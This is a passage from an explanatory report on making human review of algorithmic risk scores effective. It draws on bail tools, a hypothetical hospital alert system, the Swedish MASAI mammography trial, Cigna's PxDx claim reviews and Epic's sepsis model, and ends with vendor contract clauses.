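The officials who corrected scores well had evidence the software lacked. Hotline staff in Allegheny County spoke with callers, and Dane County's commissioners heard from lawyers. Detectives who compare a match with the same blurry image the software used have no extra evidence. Spanish officers do interview the woman, but much of what she tells them goes into the questionnaire, so they may feel the software has already taken it into account.

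The time available to review a recommendation matters less than might be expected. Utah's judges worked quickly, from a short file, and still rejected about half of the recommendations, while detectives often had days or weeks to check an alibi before making an arrest. People who must decide quickly seem to fall back on what they usually do. Utah's judges usually set cash bail, and police officers who see a computed risk level on the screen usually accept it.

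Professional independence also affects how freely people can depart from a risk score. Judges are used to defending their own decisions, the law usually gives them the final word, and few people can discipline them for ignoring a bail recommendation. Police officers, by contrast, work in a hierarchy with set procedures, and an officer who departs from the official risk level may have to justify it to a superior.

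The clearest difference is in how a mistake affects the person who makes it. Many of the judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said they face larger consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. The released person's crime may be in the news, but nobody finds out that a jailed person would not have reoffended.

Albright's model of bail decisions helps to show what a recommendation does to this imbalance. In simplified form, a judge releases a defendant if

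*p* × *m* < *d*,

where *p* is the probability of misconduct, *m* is the cost to the judge if misconduct happens after a release, and *d* is the cost to the judge of detaining someone. If *m* is 10 and *d* is 2, the judge releases anyone whose risk is below 20%. Now suppose that an official recommendation to release halves the blame, because the judge can point to it afterwards. With *m* at 5, the judge releases anyone below 40%, although the estimate of risk has not changed. A recommendation to detain would work in the opposite direction. If releasing someone against official advice doubles the blame, the threshold falls to 10%.

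This fits the evidence from Kentucky, where a recommendation changed decisions although the judges already had the scores. It may also explain a result from Virginia. The state designed its tool for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those with high scores, with no matching reduction for low scores, but sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political protection for leniency they already favoured. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes while on leave featured in attack advertisements during the 1988 presidential election. They could not test it directly, and the scores might also have persuaded judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had assumed.

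Police officers face different incentives. Raising a woman's rating in VioGén takes up patrols immediately, and if nothing happens to her, nobody can tell whether she needed the extra protection. Keeping a low rating takes no extra patrols, and if her partner attacks her, the officer can say that the software produced the rating. A detective who drops a face match may be left with an unsolved case, while a wrongful arrest first harms the person arrested. Supervisors who want officers to question results would have to change some of these incentives, for instance by recording a well-founded decision to drop a match as good work.

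## Designing and testing a review that can change the outcome

Besides incentives, an organisation setting up a review controls which decision the review covers, how many cases reach the reviewer, what the reviewer sees and who hears the result. These steps have an order because most of them need a number or a choice from the step before.

1. Name the decision that the reviewer can change.
2. Set the threshold.
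3. Count the alerts that the threshold will produce.
4. Find the staff to review that many.
5. Choose what the reviewer sees, and when.
6. Give the reviewer authority to stop the action, and give somebody authority to stop the system.
7. Make a cancellation reach everyone who got the alert.

### From the decision to the staff rota

The instruction "check the alert" does not specify what the nurse should decide. A nurse at the hypothetical hospital could be judging whether the score is plausible, whether the patient is getting worse, or whether to call the emergency team, and each judgement needs different information. Suppose the hospital wants the nurse to decide whether to call the emergency team. The nurse can control that decision only if the team does not also receive the alert directly.

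The hospital has to settle the threshold, the number of alerts and the staffing together. At five minutes each, its 575 alerts would take

575 × 5 / 60 ≈ 48 hours.

The hospital can also start from the nursing hours it has. If it has 48 hours and its senior nurses insist on ten minutes per alert, it can review only 288 alerts, so it must raise the threshold, hire more nurses or use the software on fewer wards. Lowering the threshold instead would add 505 alerts, or 42 hours of review at five minutes each, to find ten more deteriorating patients. That is about four hours of nursing per extra patient, which is probably worthwhile if the nurses have the time.

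A total also doesn't show how often alerts overlap. If the 10,000 patients pass through in 30 days and alerts arrive at random, day and night, a single reviewer would get about 19 alerts a day and spend 6.7% of the time on them. About 38 of the 575 alerts would then arrive while the reviewer was dealing with another. At the lower threshold, about 135 of 1,080 would. Real alerts will probably bunch more than this, because nurses record many patients' readings on the same round.

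The hospital should also estimate what the review will achieve before paying for it. Suppose the reviewers accept 40% of the 495 false alerts and dismiss 10% of the 80 true ones.

| | No review | With this review |
|---|---|---|
| Needless calls to the emergency team | 495 | 198 |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 20 | 28 |

The review avoids 297 needless calls and misses eight more patients, or one for every 37 calls avoided. That may be acceptable if each call takes five people away from other patients. If an alert led only to an extra set of blood pressure and oxygen readings, avoiding the calls would not justify missing those patients, and the hospital should take the readings for all 575 patients.

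### What the reviewer sees, and when

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, sorts most remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some make people weigh the evidence themselves, for instance by asking for their judgement before showing the AI's advice. Others tell people more about the system, through explanations or confidence figures.

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's output reduces over-reliance in laboratory experiments, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But in a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Results with doctors are less encouraging. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped doctors whether they saw its output before or after making their own judgment. When the skin disease assistant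 CORA was wrong, physicians who had first answered alone gave up about a third of their correct answers.

Another difficulty is that a nurse who receives an alert already knows how the software has rated the patient. To avoid this, the hospital could send her a list of patients to assess, some with an alert and some without, and show her each score only after she has recorded her view. Suppose it adds 192 patients to the 575, so that a quarter of the list has no alert. Assessing them would take another 16 hours. If the hospital picked them at random, almost none would deteriorate, since only 20 of the 9,425 patients without an alert do. If it picked them from the 505 whose scores fall between the two thresholds, about one in 50 would deteriorate, and the list would include about four of the 20 patients whom the software misses.

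Recording the nurse's view before and after they see the score also shows how the score affected it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing AI output. When they changed the rating, their reasons varied, and sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A hospital that counted higher confidence as a benefit of the software could therefore be treating deference to the AI as a benefit.

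#### Accuracy can hide a change in the reviewer's threshold

Reviewers have thresholds too. Psychologists separate how well a person can tell true alerts from false ones, called *d′*, from how readily the person says yes, called *c*:

*d′* = *z*(share of true alerts accepted) − *z*(share of false alerts accepted)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of true alerts accepted) + *z*(share of false alerts accepted)]

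Here *z* turns a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A negative *c* means the person accepts readily. Two invented nurses illustrate the difference.

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts accepted | 90% | 60% |
| False alerts accepted | 40% | 10% |
| *d′* | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| *c* | −0.51 | +0.51 |
| Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of true and false alerts | 75% | 75% |
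| Needless calls in the hospital | 198 | about 50 |
| True alerts dismissed in the hospital | 8 | 32 |

A test that reported only accuracy would rate A and B equal. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found a shift of this kind in an experiment on how AI systems present their advice. People set a cautious threshold when they saw no recommendation, and recommendations pushed them towards accepting. Experts were better at telling good cases from bad, but their thresholds moved as much as the novices' did. A hospital should therefore measure *c* with and without the score on the screen to detect a move from B to A.

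#### Explanations, warnings and training

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations tend to reduce over-reliance only when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, warns that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. This is a reason for the hospital to show the readings behind an alert, with the time of each, rather than a sentence such as "risk high because of breathing rate". A nurse can check a reading against the patient in seconds.

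Warnings have had some success. In the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI system, and warning them about its errors reduced the bias they picked up from it. Among other things, the experiments tested whether it helps to emphasise the percentage of answers the AI gets wrong. That is far more specific than the warnings about COMPAS that Wisconsin's judges receive, which may be why it worked better. A warning is also much easier to heed in a task with invented diseases than on a busy ward, where the same label appears on every alert.

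The trial in Pakistan suggests that general training is weaker. Feedback looked promising in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, but its results have also been disappointing. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The physicians saw the result of each treatment, and the results showed that all the patients were equally sensitive. They still struggled to learn that the labels were wrong.

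More specific training would have reviewers practise on the system's own mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, a first assessment without the AI, and a pause whenever its output conflicts with findings at the bedside. These proposals are sensible, but the article reports no trial of them. A hospital that adopts them can measure their effect with the same planted errors it uses for testing.

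### A second reader

Another remedy is to add a person, or to let software take one person's place. Breast screening usually has two readers, and researchers have tried several arrangements on real patients. The ScreenTrustCAD trial kept the radiologists from seeing the AI's result, so it could not sway their first reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, any examination above a set score went to a conference of radiologists, even if neither of the two had picked it out. This arrangement did better than two radiologists alone.

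The same trial tested the software as a replacement for one or both radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). These figures leave out false alarms, so they are not enough to decide whether AI can replace radiologists. In Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each image, the AI-STREAM study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without. The *Ten Years* review pools these results with those of a Swedish trial but advises against using the pooled figure, because the trials asked different questions. The Swedish design differs most from an ordinary review clause, because its score determines how many people look at each image.

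### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Software called Transpara scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that one radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists were told to call these women back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

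Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how well the score sorted the examinations.

| Score | Share of examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found per 1,000 | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 76% | One | 0.2 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 16% | One | 4.7 | 212 |
| 10 | 7% | Two | 72.3 | 14 |

About 85% of the cancers found were therefore in the 7% of examinations that two radiologists read. The software produced no score for the remaining 1% or so, and two radiologists read those as usual.

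Results for the whole trial appear in two later papers, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026). An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due, or within two years of the last one.

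| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women called back | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated that, at 50 readings an hour, the reduction among the first 80,000 women saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

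The result on interval cancers is weaker than it looks in the table. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening did not lead to 20% more of them. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its aim but did not establish a reduction. Measured sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because finding harmless cancers raises it. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening would have found, and some may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the mildest non-invasive cancers, which is reassuring on this point.

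#### Using the score to influence the radiologists

The Swedish team deliberately let the score influence the radiologists. They reasoned that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms in the low-scoring group if they knew cancer was rare there, and would look harder if they knew that one examination in 14 contained a cancer. This appears to contradict *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, which urges designers to keep reviewers' thresholds stable. The disagreement is about the reviewer's purpose. If the score is reliable and the aim is to find the most cancers with the fewest readings, it makes sense for the radiologist's threshold to move with the score. If the aim is to catch the score's mistakes, a reviewer who relaxes when the score is low will miss the cancers that were wrongly given low scores. In the analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists found only six cancers among more than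 30,000 examinations with scores from 1 to 7. This could be because there were very few to find, or because the low scores had reassured the radiologists and they missed some.

The design did protect the radiologists' judgement in other ways. They read each image before switching on the marks that showed suspicious areas, and those marks existed only for scores of 8 and above. They also called back only 38.9% of the 655 examinations that the software flagged as extra high risk, although their instructions favoured calling back. Hernström and colleagues cite this as evidence that radiologists need to have the final decision. It shows that the radiologists had real authority to overrule the software. To judge whether they used it well, we would need to know how many of the women they did not call back later turned out to have cancer.

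#### What carries over

The most useful idea for other organisations is to spend review time in proportion to risk. A hospital could have one nurse review most alerts, and have a nurse and a doctor separately review the highest-scoring fifth. That adds 115 reviews to the 575, for a total of about 58 hours at five minutes each. It would suit a hospital that worries more about needless treatment than about delay.

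The Swedish programme also had a person look at every image, however low its score. Most alert systems do nothing comparable. The hospital's 9,425 patients without an alert get only their ordinary care. To copy the Swedish result, the hospital would have to give those patients a regular check that does not depend on the software.

Several features of the Swedish trial will not transfer to other settings. Swedish screening already used two readers, so the trial could cut readings without leaving any image unread. An organisation with no reviewers has no readings to cut. A mammogram can wait a day or two for a second reader, which is too long for a patient who is collapsing. A biopsy usually settles whether a suspected cancer is real, but a welfare office has no equally conclusive way to check a fraud score. The radiologists were also unusually skilled. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five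 years' experience, and those with less than two years could not read alone. They all worked at one centre, with one make of scanner and one AI system.

The trial's safeguards are as worth copying as its allocation rule. The team decided in advance that it could stop the trial if detection in the AI group fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and it monitored the call-back rate throughout. Lång and colleagues add that any programme adopting such a system needs continuing checks on the software, since vendors keep updating it.

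### Authority to stop an alert, and to stop the system

A reviewer needs authority over the action that follows an alert. The simplest way to guarantee this is to hold the alert until the nurse has decided, so that nobody else can act on it first. This delays the response. Five minutes may be acceptable for a patient whose readings are drifting but too long for one whose heart has stopped, so the hospital could send the most extreme scores straight to the emergency team and hold the rest. It would then have to accept, and state openly, that nobody reviews the extreme alerts before the team acts.

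If the hospital sends alerts to others before the review ends, every recipient needs the cancellation as well. Suppose each recipient has a 5% chance of missing a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* recipients misses it is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 14% for three recipients and 54% for 15, the number who received the gun alert at Kenwood High School. If the nurses dismiss 297 alerts and each went to three people, about 42 of the cancellations would leave somebody acting on an alert that the nurse had already rejected. The hospital can cut the number of recipients, replace the original message on the screen instead of sending a new one, and require the emergency team to confirm the alert's current status before it sets off. The last measure helps most, because it works even if a message goes astray.

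Somebody also needs the authority to stop the whole system at any hour, and a rule for when to do it. At 19 alerts a day, random variation should rarely produce more than 32 or fewer than six. A higher count may mean that an update has changed the scores. A lower count is easier to overlook and may be more dangerous, because the software may have stopped receiving readings from some wards. The Swedish trial planned for this kind of failure by having two readers assess any examination the software could not process, as in standard screening.

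### Testing the review with planted errors

A hospital can test its reviewers only on cases where it knows the right answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice that comes in several parts, counted four outcomes separately. In the invented review from earlier in this section, the four outcomes are as follows.

| | Nurse follows the alert | Nurse overrides the alert |
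|---|---|---|
| Alert is right | 72 | 8 |
| Alert is wrong | 198 | 297 |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. A test has to measure both. The nurses here follow 40% of wrong alerts and reject 10% of right ones. They agree with the software on 270 of the 575 alerts, or 47%, but 198 of those 270 alerts were wrong. The 47% figure alone would wrongly suggest healthy scepticism.

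Planting errors is useful even at a hospital whose alerts are mostly wrong, because treatment can hide whether an alert was correct. If a nurse accepts an alert, the team treats the patient and the patient does well, nobody knows whether the alert was false or the treatment worked. Planted cases avoid this problem because they come from old records in which staff saw how the patient fared without treatment. In airport security, software similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that they were planted.

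A planted alert must never lead to treatment. The hospital could show it on a screen with the old record during ordinary work, and reveal the test as soon as the nurse has decided. But the nurse then can't see the patient, and so lacks the information that makes a nurse better than the software. A simulated ward with an actor as the patient is more realistic but too expensive for more than a few cases. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. The hospital should use the results to improve the review rather than to punish nurses, because nurses who fear punishment for accepting a planted alert will start rejecting real ones.

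#### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the hospital plants 100 false alerts and the nurses accept 40. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is approximately

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = 0.40 ± 0.10,

or roughly 30% to 50%. Applied to the hospital's 495 false alerts, that means anything from about 150 to 245 needless calls. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases. The hospital must plant true alerts as well. If the nurses dismiss 10 out of 100, the interval runs from about 6% to 17%, which corresponds to between 4 and 14 of the 80 true alerts.

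The formula assumes that the 100 decisions are independent, which is rarely true. If five nurses judge 20 planted alerts each and one of them accepts all 20, she accounts for half of the 40 acceptances, and the other four accept only a quarter of theirs. The hospital's problem is then mainly one nurse's training or workload, and an interval meant to cover other nurses would have to be much wider than the one the formula gives. Test reports should include each reviewer's results, at least in the version sent to the person who runs the rota.

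The test should also use the staff who will do the work, because experts doing their own job tend to show less automation bias. A vendor's test on students or online workers may therefore overstate the problem at a hospital. Testing nurses in a quiet training room may understate it, because they have more time there than on a night shift.

#### Comparing the software, the reviewer and both together

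To find out whether nurses with the software do better than the alternatives, the hospital needs to compare the software alone, nurses alone, and nurses with the software on the same or similar patients. Knowing that the nurses reject most false alerts is not enough. In the invented trial results below, nurses with the software call the emergency team only after an alert.

| | Deteriorating patients found, of 100 | Needless calls |
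|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 60 | 150 |
| Nurses reviewing alerts | 72 | 198 |
| Software alone | 80 | 495 |

No arrangement both finds the most patients and makes the fewest needless calls. Nurses using the software find 12 more patients than nurses alone but make 48 more needless calls, or four per extra patient. The software alone finds another eight patients but adds 297 needless calls, or about 37 per extra patient. A hospital that would make ten needless calls to find one more patient should keep the review, while one that would make 50 should drop it. The second hospital should do so even if its vendor's terms require a review, though it might then have to find a different vendor.

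The review needs repeated testing because the software, the staff and the patients all change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a paper on the oversight of AI agents, treats the quality of oversight as something to measure from how people behave while they work. Logs from daily use can supply much of the data for this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the system. A senior nurse could reassess 30 accepted alerts a month without seeing the first nurse's decision. This would take two and a half hours and would show whether nurses still check the case before they agree with an alert.

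### Signs of a nominal review

The best-documented case of suspected nominal review is at the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It flags claims in which the codes for the test or treatment and the patient's illness do not match Cigna's list, and a Cigna doctor then signs the refusal. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

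At that rate, about 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 claims took 100 hours. The hypothetical hospital would need almost half that time for 575 alerts. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours. A former Cigna doctor said that approving a batch of 50 took ten seconds. The documents also included a monthly scorecard of how many cases each doctor had handled and an estimate that only 5% of patients would appeal.

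Cigna (2023) called the portrayal inaccurate and said PxDx is ordinary code-matching software, not AI or an algorithm. It added that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. In a fuller reply, Cigna said that it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx checks, and that medical directors review claims where the codes do not match. A doctor's office can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code.

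Patients have sued Cigna, and *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) sets out both sides' accounts. The patients allege "superficial rubber-stamping by physicians". Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, though it gives no other figure in that filing. It also says the figure would not support the patients' claims even if it were right, because its directors could rely on coverage policies that experts had already written. The judge has dismissed one of the three claims and allowed the other two to proceed, one under federal law on benefit plans and one under California law on unfair competition. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the patients asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. Cigna's response is due on 11 January 2027 under the timetable both sides proposed in *Joint Stipulation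 and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

A doctor who sees only the codes that the software has already compared cannot find a mistake that the codes do not reveal. Much of both accounts could still be true, since the list may be medically sound and most claims may be decided correctly. ProPublica described a man whose doctor had ordered a $350 vitamin D test because of bone pain. Cigna refused to pay and rejected his first appeal, partly because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test itself had found one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the whole record and decided that the test had been necessary. If Cigna's estimate of a 5% appeal rate was right, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would never have had such a review, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that the refusals were correct.

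Cigna could have avoided much of the argument by describing PxDx as an automatic rule with an easy way to correct errors. A rule like this needs testing and a good appeals process, and a doctor's signature adds nothing to it. State laws that require a doctor's decision might not allow such a rule.

Speed targets can reduce a review to a formality more gradually. According to a later ProPublica article, republished by the campaign group Physicians for a National Health Program, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Debbie Day, a former medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do the cases properly in that time. According to the trade publication Formulary Watch, Day also says that speed affected raises and bonuses, while Cigna said that it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. The hospital's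 five minutes is also a target, so it matters whether a nurse who needs 15 minutes can take them without losing pay or leaving other alerts to pile up.

Several signs are visible in records that most organisations already keep, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions take less time than reading the case would | Times in the log | The alert itself contains everything relevant |
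| Many decisions share the same time | Times in the log | Staff enter their decisions together at the end of a round |
| Reviewers do not open the record | Access logs | They have just seen the patient |
| The override rate stays the same after the software gets better or worse | Logs before and after an update | The change was too small to notice |
| Most appeals succeed | Appeal results | Only people with strong cases appeal |
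| Speed counts in staff appraisals and accuracy does not | Scorecards | A separate team checks accuracy |
| The action begins before the review ends | Logs of both | The action is easy to reverse |

The table omits a low override rate because, as with the bail judges, it is weak evidence by itself. Several signs together justify testing reviewers with planted errors, which can distinguish a careful reviewer who usually agrees with the score from one who has stopped checking.

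### Keeping the reviewers' skill

A review that works in its first year may get worse if the reviewers lose their skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this the irony of automation and concludes that "Oversight degrades the overseer". As a system gets better, people practise the task less, and the cases left for them are the rare and difficult ones that need the most practice.

The clearest measurement so far of how doctors perform without AI after their centres start using it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. In a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out such growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the months before the centres introduced it, and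 in 22.4% in the months after. The doctors were experienced, and the drop came within about three months. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the pace of work could explain part of the drop.

In the Swedish trial, by contrast, the AI group's lead in detection grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have been learning to work with the software. But the trial could hardly have detected a loss of skill, because the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, and so kept reading without AI about half the time. They would lose that regular practice in a screening programme that adopted the software for everyone. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow over time if radiologists come to see the software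 as safe.

The hospital could have each nurse work one shift in ten without seeing the alerts, while a colleague receives them and steps in when needed. About 58 of the 575 alerts would then reach only the colleague. Comparing what the nurse noticed with what the software flagged would measure her unaided skill, and repeating the comparison every few months would show whether that skill was declining. The asking-first list serves the same purpose on ordinary shifts, because the nurse has to assess each patient before she sees a score.

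New nurses present a harder problem because, unlike those who learned the work before the software arrived, they may never acquire the skill to do it unaided. The hospital could require them to pass a test on assessing cases without the software before they review alerts, much as the Swedish trial kept the least experienced radiologists from reading alone. It would also need those nurses to work without a score whenever the vendor suspended the service.

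## Writing an agreement that matches duties to control

A hospital can design a good review process and still have little control over how many false alerts reach its nurses, because the vendor builds and updates the software. The agreement should give each party the duties it can carry out. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a law firm's advice on contracts, recommends placing each risk with the party "best positioned to understand, control, and mitigate it".

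Matching duties to control is easy when only one party can reduce a risk. The vendor should be responsible for a faulty update, and the hospital for a shift with too few nurses. It is harder when both parties can reduce the same loss, as with false alerts, where the vendor can send fewer and the nurses can reject more.

### Sharing the cost of false alerts

In the invented hospital, the nurses accept 198 of the 495 false alerts, and each accepted alert sends the emergency team on a needless call. If each call costs $2,000 in staff time, unnecessary tests and delayed care for other patients, the 198 calls cost $396,000. The vendor can halve the false alerts for $60,000 without missing more patients. The hospital can spend $80,000 to give its nurses more time and training, which cuts the share of false alerts they accept from 40% to 20%.

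| Who acts | Needless calls | Cost of the calls | Cost of prevention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 198 | $396,000 | $0 | $396,000 |
| Hospital only | 99 | $198,000 | $80,000 | $278,000 |
| Vendor only | 99 | $198,000 | $60,000 | $258,000 |
| Both | about 50 | $99,000 | $140,000 | $239,000 |

The total cost is lowest when both the hospital and the vendor act, but standard terms make the hospital bear the whole loss. The hospital would then spend its $80,000, because that saves it $198,000. The vendor could save the hospital another $99,000 by spending $60,000, but would receive none of the savings. The total cost would stay at $278,000, which is $39,000 more than necessary. The vendor might still act to keep the customer or to sell the improvement elsewhere, but only if hospitals measure their false alerts and can switch to another product.

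If the vendor instead had to pay for every needless call, it would act, but the hospital would have no financial reason to, and the total would be $258,000.

Splitting the loss by percentage does not work here either. Once one party has acted, the other's measure saves $99,000 in total. The vendor will spend $60,000 only if it bears at least 61% of the loss, and the hospital will spend $80,000 only if it bears at least 81%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so under any split at least one of them does better by doing nothing.

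The parties can solve this by making each one responsible for the number it controls. Suppose the vendor pays $400 for every false alert above 248. That is the average cost of a false alert when nurses accept one in five. A vendor that did nothing would owe about $99,000, so it would rather spend the $60,000. The hospital still bears the cost of every needless call its nurses make, so it has a reason to spend its $80,000. The hospital could instead pay the vendor for the improvement, at any price between $60,000 and $99,000.

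Either arrangement needs a safeguard, because a vendor can cut false alerts simply by raising the threshold, which would miss more patients. The payment should therefore depend on sensitivity staying at 80%. The calculation also leaves out harm to patients whom the software or the nurses miss, which is much harder to price. In practice, the parties seldom know each other's costs, so a vendor may exaggerate what an improvement would cost.

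### Epic's sepsis score and the case for local testing

A clause about false alerts is useful only if the parties know how many to expect. The best-known evidence that buyers have to find this out for themselves concerns a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, whose records software many American hospitals use, released the score in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

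In 2021 researchers tested Epic's sepsis score on nearly 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the score rated 63% at separating patients with sepsis from the rest, on a scale where 50% is guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The score would have flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those had sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that it also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

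Much of the gap came from how each side defined success. Epic had trained the score to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. One input was whether the patient was on antibiotics, so the score could do well by flagging patients whom a doctor already suspected of having sepsis. The Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists earlier tests elsewhere, with results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the score performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

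Epic released a second version in 2022, which it can adjust using each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems that had made this adjustment. They set the threshold at each system so that the software caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last row below is a rough calculation from their figures.

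| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of them | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per 10,000 | 1,900 | 1,500 | 800 | 500 |

The new version beat the old one at every site, where the old one's precision had been 7% to 14%. But to reach the same sensitivity, Michigan's staff would still have to check nearly four times as many patients as MetroHealth's. A hospital that copied another's threshold could send far too many alerts or miss most of its cases.

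The 60% figure also excludes people who developed sepsis during their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the score in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the software caught only about 42% of the total in advance.

More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. When a review of 22 studies found weak results for Epic's scores, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and that Epic already gives customers guidance consistent with the review's call for local testing (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). A hospital that asks for a local test is asking for something this vendor says it supports.

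Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, shows how to run a silent test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group trained the second version of the model on about 250,000 past visits, then ran it on 198,494 later ones. The software scored every patient every 15 minutes, but no clinician saw the scores, so they could not affect treatment and distort the results. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers used. A vendor could keep a promise about accuracy under one definition and break it under another.

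### Clauses to negotiate

#### Accuracy on the buyer's own data

The accuracy clause should state the sensitivity and specificity that the software must reach on the hospital's own records, the definition of deterioration, the threshold, and which patients the test excludes. It should also allow for chance. If only 100 of 10,000 patients deteriorate, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of about eight percentage points either way. Software with a true sensitivity of 80% would score below 80% in about 44% of tests. The parties could agree that a result below 72% is a breach and that a result between 72% and 80% leads to a second test. Specificity is much easier to check, because the 9,900 patients who do not deteriorate give a margin of less than half a percentage point.

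National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends different terms for pilot use and full use. A hospital can then run the software silently and end the contract without penalty if the results are poor.

#### Notice of changes

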